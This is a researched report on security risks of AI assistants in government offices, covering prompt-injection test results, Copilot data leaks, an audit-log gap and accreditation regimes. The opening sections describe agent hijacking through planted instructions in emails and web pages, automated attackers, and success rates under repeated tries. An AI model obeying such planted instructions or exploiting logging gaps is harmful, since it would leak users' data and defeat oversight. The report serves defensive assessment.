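In December 2025 OpenAI disclosed that its own testers had found a weakness in ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an agent that can act for the user, to a new class of prompt injection hidden in ordinary web pages (eWeek, *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats*, 2025). OpenAI retrained the model, strengthened safeguards, and warned that such attacks were unlikely to disappear soon.

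### How often models obey planted instructions

A disclosed flaw proves that an assistant can fail, but not how often. In January 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, one of the first official attempts to measure how often agents fail. The testers gave an agent simulated office tools and an ordinary job, and planted a harmful instruction in the material it had to read. The agent ran on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had resisted earlier attacks well.

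The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for the same model, and the strongest of these worked 81% of the time on tasks they had not used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, including a travel service and a bank.

Success rates varied widely between planted tasks, which CAISI's averages don't show. Emailing out the user's largest files, the task closest to espionage, succeeded much less often than most. CAISI warned against dismissing it for that reason, because losing those files would do far more damage than sending a harmless email to a stranger.

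The models CAISI tested are long out of date, but newer ones have faced many more attackers. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models in a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, and that at least one attempt succeeded against every model. Because one success per model is a low bar with so many attempts, the result shows little more than that none of the 13 was immune.

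In the competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others, and more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that worked on a resistant model usually worked on less resistant ones too, while the reverse was much less common. The organisers disguised the models' names so that participants could not pick a favourite target. They also turned off step-by-step reasoning in most models to make the comparison fair, so an office that leaves it on might see different results.

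The newest figures are in system cards, the documents in which developers describe their tests of a model. OpenAI's August 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 matter for government because agencies got that model in ChatGPT the same month. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that the Sol version failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's rules, but on 3.77% of attacks hidden in material the agent reads, such as emails, web pages and files. An outsider writing to a ministry would be making the second kind of attack, which worked about 75 times as often. OpenAI generated the direct attacks with its own automated attacker. The percentages are shares of attempts in its test environments, not the odds of a real breach.

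Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, has much lower figures. Gray Swan tested the model with 1,804 attacks from its competitions, chosen because they had worked on several other models. A single try succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time. Among other developers' models, the lowest success rate at 15 tries was 9.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's failures were mostly in scenarios where the agent operated a screen as a person would. No attack succeeded in scenarios where it called software tools, which is closer to how an office assistant works.

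These low rates help a government office only if it uses Claude, and the Pentagon now relies mostly on other companies' models.

### The same model against stronger attackers

The competition attacks were not written for Fable 5.1, and Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. It therefore also reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains to find weaknesses. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, and the results changed a great deal when Gray Swan improved Shade.

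| Attacker in the coding test | Extra filter against planted instructions | Share of tries that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Shade | Off | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Earlier Shade | On | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade | Off | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade | On | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

All four rows are for Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded in 2% of tries in one row and 57% in another, depending on the attacker and the filter, so a quoted success rate means little without a description of the attack. VentureBeat reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test in February 2026. Seven months later, some of Anthropic's worst results came from its coding tests.

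The last column is more worrying for a ministry. Against the stronger attacker, the filter cut the share of successful tries by more than three-quarters but protected only two more scenarios, so an attacker who could keep trying still got through in 36 of 40.

Anthropic reasonably objects that these test conditions favor attackers far more than real life does. Shade trained on the same scenarios that Gray Swan then used in the test, whereas real attackers do not usually know how their target has set up its assistant, and each failed attempt raises their risk of detection. CAISI's results partly weaken this objection, because its attacks also worked in settings they were not designed for. A foreign intelligence service can also buy the commercial version of most of these products and study it at leisure, although it cannot see a department's own settings.

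When one of Anthropic's safety filters flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer in place of Fable 5.1. This happened for about 64% of requests in the test with the stronger attacker, and every successful attack was against the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a hijacking. A department that chooses a product for its newest model may therefore depend on an older model's defences for some of its work.

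### Counting repeated tries

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 4.7%, that chance is about 38% for ten tries and about 99% for a hundred. The measured figures rise more slowly than this.

| Model tested | Reported by | One try | Repeated tries, as measured | Repeated tries, if independent |
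|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | CAISI | 57% | 80% after 25 | Over 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 | 38%; 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | VentureBeat | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.1% | 0.7% after 10; 1.0% after 15 | 1.0%; 1.5% |

The second row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which describes attacks that Gray Swan rated "very strong". The rows use different attacks and tasks, so they do not show a trend from one model to the next. Within each row, the last two columns differ because some combinations of attack and task fail nearly every time and others succeed nearly every time. An attacker who has failed 50 times has therefore probably picked a hard case.

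What a low average success rate means for an office with many staff depends on how the successes are spread across emails. Suppose a tester has 1,000 different planted emails that work 0.1% of the time on average. If each email works once in a thousand tries, sending any one of them to 2,000 officials whose assistants all read it would produce about two successes. If instead one email works every time and the other 999 never do, most senders would get nothing, but a sender who had found the right email would succeed with all 2,000 officials. The published averages fit either case, though the measurements on repeated tries suggest something in between. Anthropic similarly notes in its system card that an attacker need not choose a victim, since one successful email can mislead every agent that summarises it.

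Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 as a browser agent in 110 environments, ten times in each, and no attack succeeded with the model's strongest safeguards on. As a rule of thumb, after *n* independent tries without a success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, or roughly 0.3% for 1,100 tries. If all ten tries in an environment tend to go the same way, the test amounts to only 110 cases, and the limit is closer to 3%. Testers had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model. OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, though it was discussing tests of the model's alignment rather than prompt injection.

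### Is the problem shrinking?

On the same set of known attacks, the chance of a success within 15 tries fell from 6.5% for Claude Fable 5 to 1.0% for its successor, Fable 5.1. The stronger Shade attacker's success rate also fell, from 87% of tries to 57%, but that drop was due more to the rerouting of requests, because only Fable 5 failed on requests it answered itself, while the older substitute model failed for both.

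New models are not always safer than the ones before them. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an outside review by the Norwegian research organisation Simula, found that Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, and its safeguards were worse at blocking prompt injection. The reviewers complained that Anthropic had disclosed this quietly beneath a reassuring headline, and they found similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Because developers choose which tests to run and how to summarise them, the tables are a better guide than the summary to whether a model has improved.

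Gray Swan found that Anthropic had mislabelled some runs for earlier system cards, reporting that the model's reasoning was off when it was on. Anthropic corrected the figures in September.

### From test systems to a ministry's network

Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) sorts this kind of evidence into four levels. Level A covers mechanisms that researchers build and measure under controlled conditions. Level B covers weaknesses shown in a real product or published system, where nobody has established malicious use. Level C requires a confirmed incident outside the laboratory, and level D is for hypotheses. Most of the measurements above belong at level A. EchoLeak belongs at level B, because researchers showed the flaw in a product on sale but nobody is known to have used it on a victim. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known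 case of someone "weaponizing" prompt injection to take data from a working AI system, which makes it sound more like level C than their own timeline supports.

Matsuoka also warns against combining steps that different researchers have demonstrated separately and reporting the result as an attack that happened. That warning applies here because researchers have shown that a planted email can mislead Copilot, and investigators have shown that state actors want officials' mail, but no published case shows a state actor using a planted email to get officials' mail through Copilot.

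It is also hard to measure how closely these tests match conditions in a government office. None of the success rates above comes from Copilot in GCC High or the DoD cloud. Both keep web search off by default, which should lower the risk because the assistant then does not read web pages written by strangers. Attackers could still use incoming email and any systems that administrators have linked through connectors. A department's own filters, its choice of model and whether it lets agents act without approval would all change the success rate, but nobody has published measurements of these effects.

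The tests also leave out intruders who have taken over an official's session. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection would answer their questions.

Security tests are moving closer to real products. Gray Swan has run its competition repeatedly since late 2025, most recently in August 2026. In November, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a three-week public contest with large prizes for hijacking finished agent products rather than bare models. The report comes from Reflection, one of the companies whose technology the Pentagon is putting on classified networks. Reflection co-sponsored the contest and calls it the largest and most realistic test of its kind so far. A finished product includes the filters and approval steps that surround the model, so the results should be a better guide to what an attacker would meet in an office, but they don't measure how often attackers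 will try.

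## Leaks and errors in everyday use

Assistants and the file systems beneath them also fail when nobody is attacking them. Staff have found papers through Copilot that they should not have been able to open. Microsoft's software has failed to apply customers' rules about confidential mail and has left some uses of files out of its audit log. The acting head of an American cyber agency reportedly put government papers into a public version of ChatGPT. None of the published accounts involves a foreign intelligence service, so they cannot show whether a spy would have noticed or used these openings. These failures matter for espionage because some let a thief reach more with one stolen account, and others leave gaps in the record that an investigator would need.

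### Papers that staff should not have found

Australian government agencies tried Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2024. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole-of-government adoption of generative AI*, some participants used it to reach documents they should not have had permission to open. This happened mostly because their organisations had not checked how they stored and secured documents before adopting Copilot. An agency representative blamed poor information management in SharePoint and called it a governance problem, not a Copilot problem. The report does not count the documents opened this way.

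They also found that Copilot did not work with labels from Janusseal, another supplier's product that some agencies used to mark sensitive files. Interviewees thought staff might gain access to information they had no permission for. Microsoft replied that this was a labelling issue rather than a security one, that Copilot had a built-in fail-safe, and that a more permanent fix was on the way. During the trial, some agencies banned sensitive information from Copilot while others allowed it, and some did not let staff transcribe meetings. Someone who stole a Copilot account would therefore have found much more in some agencies than in others.

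American inspectors have examined the underlying weakness in more detail, though in offices where no AI assistant was involved. In November 2023 an employee at a Veterans Affairs medical centre complained that anyone who searched the internal network for a colleague could find that colleague's documents. The department's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) confirmed the complaint in *Improper Sharing of Sensitive Information on Cloud-Based Collaborative Applications* (2025). Inspectors searched from their own accounts and found performance evaluations, complete bank account details, and patients' names beside their scheduled procedures, all of which any authorised employee in the country could also have found.

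The department had more than 200,000 SharePoint sites in July 2024 and over 142,000 people administering them. One administrator could not monitor the roughly 800 pages at a single facility. The inspectors did not try to count the exposed files, but thought more cases were highly likely. The department accepted all six recommendations, including removing the files, consolidating sites and using automated tools to detect improper sharing. The inspectors had closed two of the six when they published in April 2025.

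The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had a similar problem. *SharePoint Online Access and Security Controls Need Improvement* (2026), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), found that no one had reported how access was controlled for 8,613 of the 18,353 SharePoint sites it examined. The auditors then tested three sites more closely, and the IRS could not justify the access of 415 of their 479 authorised users.

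Seven of 20 sampled IRS SharePoint sites held personal or tax data, which staff are not supposed to keep there. One had nearly 2,000 tax return files and 725 Social Security numbers. The auditors picked the 20 sites by judgement, so the result can't be generalised to the whole IRS. The seven sites had the wrong sensitivity labels for this data, so a rule that used labels to keep files out of an assistant would probably have missed it.

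The IRS once had a tool that scanned for sensitive files but could not move it to the new system. Site administrators had to check files by hand. The average site holds about 5,000 files, and all the sites together hold roughly 90 million. The IRS has agreed to introduce an automated tool.

One estimate covers many organisations, but it comes from Concentric AI, which sells a remedy and so gains from a high figure. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* cites Concentric's 2025 finding that 16% of business-critical data in the average Microsoft 365 tenant is open too widely. Bastion's *Microsoft Copilot Is Reading Your Confidential Emails*, another vendor's article, adds that Concentric analysed more than 550 million records and found an average of 802,000 files at risk per organisation. If those files are the 16%, the average organisation had about 5 million business-critical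 files, and the analysis covered perhaps 110 organisations at most. Organisations that let Concentric scan their files may also have already suspected a problem. The inspectors have nothing to sell, but they tested only a few sites closely.

Petri also lists common causes, such as a site shared with a built-in group that contains every employee, or a folder inside a restricted library that more people can open than the library. These mistakes vary from office to office, so a ministry can learn little about its own files from an average. Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, took a similar view after working with a university that was piloting Copilot. It wants each organisation to do its own assessment, based on the data it holds and the tasks it has in mind.

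A thief with a stolen account, as in the hypothetical trade ministry, could reach all these open files, sometimes without an assistant. At Veterans Affairs, a search for a colleague's name was enough to find such files. Retrieval also turns them up for honest staff, who may then report them. The Australian agencies learned of some of their badly stored papers this way during a trial, before a wider rollout.

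### Confidential mail in Copilot's summaries

On 21 January 2026, customers began reporting that Copilot Chat was summarising confidential emails despite their data loss prevention policies, which are rules meant to keep labelled files and emails out of Copilot. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes a notice of 3 February in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Mail in other folders did not appear to be affected. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February and later completed the rollout worldwide for enterprise customers.

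Microsoft has not said how many customers the fault affected, though Copilot had about 15 million paid seats at the time. The notice also appeared on a support site for NHS staff in England, according to TahawulTech. The NHS told the BBC that the contents of any processed emails stayed with the people who wrote them, and that no patient information had been exposed.

Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization* printed in full a statement in which Microsoft said that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. That is plausible, because the user had written the affected messages. An intruder in the account could have opened them in Outlook, but departments add such rules because they do not want software to search and summarise their most sensitive mail. Copilot normally stores its answers in the user's mailbox, so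 summaries of confidential messages may have stayed there after Microsoft fixed the code.

At least 20 days passed between the first reports and the rollout of the fix. The fault may be much older, as Microsoft had not explained whether it came from a recent change or had always been there. Office365ITPros thought a simple test of the Sent Items folder should have caught it.

The same article describes a test in which the rule worked. The writer sent a labelled email about a fictitious Project Bunny and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. The reply still confirmed that a confidential message about the project existed.

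These policies may not apply to other companies' assistants. In May 2026 Microsoft used Copilot and several rival tools to summarise the same SharePoint files and reported that some of the tools did not apply its data loss prevention policy. Microsoft sells one of the products it compared, so an office should repeat the test on its own files. Microsoft also noted that when ChatGPT Enterprise or Gemini Enterprise uses a synced connector, access follows the permissions at the last sync. People who have just lost access to a folder could therefore still read it through the assistant until the next sync.

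Data loss prevention is weaker still against a fine-tuned model, which might paraphrase a restricted pay policy for an employee. Bhatt and colleagues point out that such tools cannot detect whether an answer came from documents the employee is not allowed to read.

### The gap in the audit log

The other confirmed product error affected the audit log. In early July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the software company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot could summarise a file without logging that it had used the file. He found this by chance, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures*, and reported it to Microsoft. The AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry* records that the company rated the flaw "important" and fixed it on 17 August 2025.

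Microsoft told Korman that it would not notify customers, so he published the flaw himself. Microsoft also did not give the flaw a CVE number, the public identifier that security staff use to track known weaknesses. It was more open about the confidential-mail fault, and ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* described the company's notice to affected users. Customers had nothing to install in either case, but a department that had investigated a suspected leak in the summer of 2025 needed to know that the log might be incomplete. Otherwise, its staff could have taken a missing entry as proof that nobody had used Copilot to read a file.

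Most of the public detail comes from Korman, and nobody has published the number of missing entries or the date the fault began. Departments cannot count the missing entries from logs that never recorded them. Under the default 180-day retention period, the last entries from before the fix would have expired in mid-February 2026, so many departments can no longer check for suspicious gaps.

heise online's *AI assistant* points out that a curious employee, or one whom attackers had bribed, could have gathered information undetected. The bribed employee is the case closest to espionage. A recruited official signs in from the right laptop at the usual hours and has permission to open the files, which leaves the record of what the official read as one of the few things that could raise suspicion.

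Departments can lose that record without any fault in Copilot. The IRS began moving its files to SharePoint Online in January 2022 but did not switch on the audit logs until October 2024. More than half its sites (9,543) relied on those logs to show who had given whom access, so site administrators could not do the access reviews that IRS rules required twice a year. TIGTA reports that the IRS has since told site owners to review the logs every month.

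In February 2024 an employee at the University of Agder in Norway discovered documents containing personal data in Teams folders open to staff who had no need for them. The European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian SA issues administrative fine to the University of Agder* dates the breach from August 2018, when the university started using Teams. Some documents listed 64 refugees from Ukraine with their addresses, phone numbers and residence status, according to GRIP's *Norwegian university fined for GDPR violations when using Microsoft Teams*. A state at war with Ukraine might well want such a list. The university had no proper log of Teams activity for most of the breach, so it could not detect whether anyone had read the documents improperly. Norway's data protection authority fined the university in September 2024.

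It is also hard to know what counts as normal use. VA OIG (2026) reviewed two general chat tools at Veterans Affairs, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and found that two offices had coordinated the department's health care AI in 2025 without a formal governance relationship. TechTarget reported that thousands of health staff use the tools, but that the department cannot measure how widely they use them for clinical work. The inspectors were worried about patient safety, but the same lack of information would make it harder to notice when an account's queries became unusual.

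### Official papers in public chatbots

Staff themselves can also take information out of government systems. On 27 January 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting director of CISA, had uploaded contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT in summer 2025. CISA defends federal networks against foreign hackers. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) says that the documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only". At the time, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees CISA, blocked ChatGPT for most of its staff. Three officials said that Gottumukkala had asked for an exception soon after arriving in May.

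Unnamed officials and CISA disagree about the rest. The officials said that security sensors detected the uploads in August 2025, with several alerts in the first week of that month alone. CISA's spokeswoman said that Gottumukkala, the acting director, last used ChatGPT in mid-July, with permission and "with DHS controls in place", and that his use was short and limited. She neither confirmed nor denied the uploads. DHS reviewed the matter, but its conclusions and the number of documents it examined are not publicly known.

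In a letter of 5 February 2026, Senator Chuck Grassley asked for a list and copies of the documents and the findings of the review, and asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI to have the files removed. He set a deadline of 19 February (Grassley, 2026). Later that month Gottumukkala moved to another post at DHS. Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) linked the move to wider doubts about his qualifications, including a failed polygraph test, so it should not be read as a penalty for the uploads.

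A foreign intelligence service can learn from contracting papers which companies supply an agency and what the agency is buying, which helps it choose its next targets. Once an official uploads the papers to OpenAI's public chatbot, the company holds a copy, and the government's logs cannot show who reads it. A thief would need to break into OpenAI or take over the official's chat account, which may lack the sign-in rules that protect a work account. No published evidence shows that anyone did either in this case.

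If the officials are right, the DHS sensors caught the uploads because they monitored for government data leaving its systems. They would probably have missed an official retyping a paragraph on a personal phone. This is one argument for giving staff an approved tool such as DHSChat, which the department set up to keep what users type inside federal networks. Approved tools keep documents under the government's rules and logs, but someone who takes over a work account could also get access to them.

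## What security accreditation checks

US officials may put some government papers into an approved assistant but not into a public chatbot. Approval means that an outside assessor has examined how the vendor runs its service and that an agency official has accepted the remaining risk. Most of the examination covers matters common to any cloud service, such as encryption, staff screening, sign-in and logging. It includes little on failures specific to assistants, such as obeying an instruction in a stranger's email or searching a folder that too many people can open.

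### From the vendor's plan to the agency's signature

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses cloud services once so that many civilian agencies can reuse the result. In June 2026 it published new rules that become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). Vendors can adopt them early, so old and new terms are both in use. FedRAMP has two routes to authorization, and on the older one, Rev5, an agency usually sponsors the vendor.

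The vendor first describes its service and how it protects customers' data. It used to do this in a system security plan, but FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* replaces most of that plan with a "security decision record", on the grounds that agencies need to know what a vendor has done much more than what it plans to do. The vendor must also account for each control, or security measure, on a list drawn from a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). FedRAMP (2026) lists about 155 controls for Class B, the class that replaced the old Low level. They include encryption, staff screening, event logging, penetration testing, fire protection and emergency lighting. No control on the list mentions AI in its title. The list also omits least privilege, the rule that each account gets only the access its work requires. NIST recommends that rule only for more sensitive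 systems.

An outside firm then checks the vendor's record. FedRAMP used to call these firms third-party assessment organisations, or 3PAOs, and now calls them independent assessors (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, 2026). For Class B, the firm must have finished its assessment within the three months before the vendor applies. An assessor can update an older assessment, up to nine months old, by reviewing what has changed. The vendor must also have checked its own evidence within the seven days before applying. It must apply in its own name, because FedRAMP found that applications from assessors caused confusion about who was responsible for the information.

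Older FedRAMP guidance on penetration testing refers testers to a 2008 NIST manual, which predates prompt injection. A tester who knows about the technique can still try it on an assistant.

On the sponsored route, a senior agency official first weighs the evidence in light of how the agency intends to use the service, then signs an authority to operate, formally accepting the risk of running it. The agency sends the signed letter to FedRAMP, which reviews the whole package and decides whether to certify the service.

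Every other agency that wants the service still has to sign its own authority to operate. FedRAMP says far too many people, inside and outside government, took "FedRAMP authorization" to mean that the whole government had accepted the risk. It now uses "certification" instead to prevent that mistake.

When an agency decides whether to authorize an assistant, it could also examine its own tenant, including which sites are open to all staff, which connectors are on, and how long audit logs are kept. FedRAMP assesses the vendor, but customers control these settings. Veterans Affairs and the IRS overshared their own files, so even a perfect assessment of Microsoft would not have found the problem.

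In May, FedRAMP (2026) posted a public preview of the new rules. Under the preview, agencies may ask questions about the evidence, but they may not place extra security requirements on a certified service unless the agency head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need. This wording means a department would need a formal finding before it could make passing a prompt-injection test a condition of signing with a vendor.

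After approval, the vendor has to keep supplying evidence, including a quarterly report. FedRAMP used to call this stage "continuous monitoring" but found that people took that to mean scanning for known flaws, so it now calls the vendor's duties "ongoing certification". A vendor that neglects these duties loses its certification. Agencies must still monitor their own systems.

Three of the 2026 changes give agencies more to check for themselves:

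- Vendors no longer file dated plans for fixing weaknesses. They publish a list of weaknesses they have accepted, because FedRAMP concluded that most of the old plans were a way of living with a weakness for a long time.
- FedRAMP has dropped most of the values it used to set within the controls, and vendors now propose their own. Audit record retention is on the Class B list, for example, but an agency should look up how long the vendor actually keeps its records.
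- FedRAMP no longer assumes that all of an agency's data and metadata is sensitive, and it expects government-validated encryption only for data that is. Vendors must document where they use it. An agency should find out whether its vendor treats staff questions as sensitive.

### Classes and the 20x route

FedRAMP used to grade services Low, Moderate or High, according to how much harm a breach could do. Since the summer of 2026 it has called these grades Classes B, C and D, and a new Class A serves vendors working towards a higher one. FedRAMP changed the names because agencies must also grade their own systems as low, moderate or high, and people confused the two grades. According to Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls*, FedRAMP's 2023 lists had 156 controls for Low, 323 for Moderate and 410 for High. Higher grades mostly require more controls and stronger evidence for them, which does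 not necessarily mean closer study of an AI model.

The newer route, 20x, replaces most of the written explanation with evidence that software can collect and update. A vendor shows that it meets the security outcomes that FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists under headings such as identity, logging, change management, supply chain and recovery. One indicator limits each user or device to the resources it needs, and another requires the vendor to review its logs persistently. The indicators apply to all cloud services.

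An assessor could consider an assistant's weaknesses under some of FedRAMP's indicators, such as the one covering reviews that keep a component's exposure to attack as small as possible. But automated evidence works best for questions with a definite answer, such as whether encryption is on. Resistance to prompt injection is measured as a rate, which depends heavily on the attacker. A vendor could report that rate automatically, but it would mean little unless FedRAMP also specified the attack to test against.

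FedRAMP opened 20x to all vendors for Class A on 3 August 2026 and for Classes B and C on 31 August. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported on 3 November that Perplexity, which sells an AI search service, had become the first company to earn a full Class C certification under the new rules. GSA and the Department of Agriculture can now use its enterprise product with live web search. That search brings in pages written by strangers, which can contain planted instructions, and the indicators Perplexity met do not mention this risk.

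Other assistants are at different stages:

- OpenAI's ChatGPT has a Class C certification from the 20x pilot.
- Google's Gemini for Government has one in Class B, also from the pilot. The Pentagon's permission to use Gemini with CUI comes from a separate Defense Department process, so the Class B listing is no guide to what the military version may hold.
- Anthropic has a product among the nearly 100 that have begun the 20x process.

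FedRAMP says agencies already use the pilot products widely, but it lacks data on how much. There was no 20x certification in Class D by early November, though FedScoop reported that FedRAMP planned to start a Class D pilot between October 2026 and March 2027. For now, vendors can reach that class only through Rev5. FedRAMP will stop taking new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027, and existing certifications will last until at least the end of 2028.

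### New models after approval

Vendors replace models several times a year, much faster than FedRAMP could repeat an assessment. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), the vendor puts each change into one of these categories:

| Type of change | Notice to agencies | Example for an AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | None | Ordinary patches and updates |
| Adaptive | Within 10 business days after the change | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services |
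| Transformative | At least 30 business days before, again at least 10 before, and within 5 after | Adding an AI capability that affects federal data in a new way, such as training on it |

OpenAI added GPT-5.6 to the already approved ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2026. The update looks like an adaptive change, but OpenAI has not published how it classified it, and the new rules were still optional for most existing services that month. With an adaptive change, an agency's staff could be using a new model for two weeks before the notice is due. The notice must summarise any new risks the vendor has identified, but it need not include a measured rate of prompt injection or a comparison with the previous model.

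Agencies do not approve the changes vendors make to their services, though an agency can always stop using a service, and FedRAMP can require a vendor under a corrective plan to get approval in advance. Vendors asked for permission under an older process, but FedRAMP's board voted to support wide use of notices instead, according to MeriTalk. FedRAMP (2026) said in February that it wanted agencies to get new capabilities "without undue delay" and that vendors would still have to manage changes strictly.

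Adopting new models quickly can improve security. Anthropic's newer Fable 5.1 resisted known attacks much better than Fable 5, so an agency that waited months for approval would have kept the weaker model. But a new model can also be worse, as Simula's reviewers found with Mythos 5. FedRAMP's rule puts both kinds of change in the same category because it considers where federal data goes, not how easily an outsider can mislead the model.

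Adding agents to an assistant that could only answer questions would probably count as transformative, because agents can change data as well as read it. But if an agency switches on a connector that the vendor already offers, the vendor doesn't have to give notice because the change is in the customer's settings, even though it may increase exposure more than adding agents would.

The May preview also directed agencies to encourage the use of commercial cloud services and to avoid giving vendors a reason to build government-only versions. Commercial versions get new features and fixes sooner, but foreign intelligence services can buy them too.

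### Impact levels and CMMC

The Defense Department adds its own scale to FedRAMP's. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs many of the department's networks, grades cloud services by the most sensitive information they may hold. Impact Level 2 is for public information and other data that needs little protection. Level 4 is for CUI, Level 5 for more sensitive CUI and unclassified national security systems, and Level 6 for information up to Secret. DISA gives the vendor a provisional authorisation, but the command that wants to use the service must still sign its own authority to operate. The higher levels mostly add rules on who may run the service and how far the vendor must separate it from other customers' systems.

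Microsoft describes GCC as aligned to FedRAMP High and Defense Department Level 2, GCC High as aligned to FedRAMP High and Level 4, and the DoD cloud as aligned to Level 5. GCC and GCC High therefore have the same FedRAMP grade and differ only in their Defense Department level. "Aligned to" is looser than "certified for", and Microsoft applies it to each cloud as a whole, so a buyer should confirm that an approval covers Copilot and the particular features the agency wants, as well as mail and file storage.

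Contractors hold a lot of defence information in their own offices. The department checks how they protect it using the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which has three levels. Level 1 has 15 basic requirements for companies that handle only routine contract information. Level 2, for companies with CUI, has the 110 requirements of a NIST standard. Level 3 adds 24 more for work that advanced hackers are likely to target. The department began putting CMMC into contracts in November 2025, relying mainly on companies' self-assessments at first. It was due to start requiring outside assessors for many Level 2 contracts a year later.

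CMMC addresses oversharing more directly than FedRAMP because the assessor examines the customer as well as its suppliers. Level 2 requires a company to limit each account to what its user needs, control where CUI can flow, and keep audit records. An assessor could therefore fail a contractor whose Copilot users can all open a folder of missile drawings. A federal agency with the same folder would face no equivalent outside check before it turned on the assistant. However, CMMC has no requirement that names prompt injection, and it does not cover the government's own offices.

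### Australia, Britain and France

In Australia, each agency decides for itself whether to authorise a cloud service. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, endorses individual assessors under the Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP). An assessor compares the service with the Directorate's *Information Security Manual* and writes a report on the service's strengths and weaknesses. The agency's authorising officer reads the report and makes the decision, as the assessor does not pass or fail the service. The Directorate used to certify cloud services itself but ended that scheme in 2020.

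The Australian manual also has a control directing people who build software on language models to address the ten weaknesses on a widely used industry list. The list begins with prompt injection and includes giving a model too much power to act, so an IRAP assessor has a written basis for asking a vendor about both. The oversharing in the government's Copilot trial came from the agencies' own files, and the manual did not prevent it.

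British departments have even more freedom, since Britain has no equivalent of a FedRAMP certificate. The National Cyber Security Centre publishes 14 cloud security principles, including encryption in transit, separation between customers, staff vetting and audit information for customers. Suppliers explain how they meet the principles, often with certificates from other schemes, and a senior official in the department decides whether the risk is acceptable. The last principle concerns the customer's own secure use of the service, so the assessment at least partly covers the department's settings. Since 2023, independent reviewers have also checked departments' most important systems under a government programme called GovAssure.

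This approach lets a department consider an assistant's particular risks without waiting for a central list to change, but it depends on the department having staff who know what to ask. Two British departments could buy the same product at the same time and accept quite different risks, and neither would have to publish its reasoning.

France has the most extensive rules on the vendor's nationality. Its cyber security agency, ANSSI, qualifies cloud services under a scheme called SecNumCloud. Version 3.2 of the requirements, from 2022, covers the usual technical matters and also protection from the laws of countries outside the European Union. The provider must have its head office in the EU. Shareholders from outside the EU may hold no more than 24% of the company individually and 39% together. Microsoft could not qualify in its own name, so the French companies Orange and Capgemini set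 up a joint venture, Bleu, to offer Microsoft's cloud software under French control.

The ownership rules address the risk that a foreign government could order the provider to hand over data. For a French ministry, that includes the United States government. American agencies buying from American companies under FedRAMP do not face this risk. The rules do not protect against a hacker using a stolen session, and the 2022 text predates office assistants that search a ministry's files.

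### Rules written for AI

NIST is working on AI overlays for its controls. An overlay adds to and adjusts the standard catalogue for a particular technology. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* covers five planned uses, including an organisation's use of a language-model assistant, a single agent and several agents working together. NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

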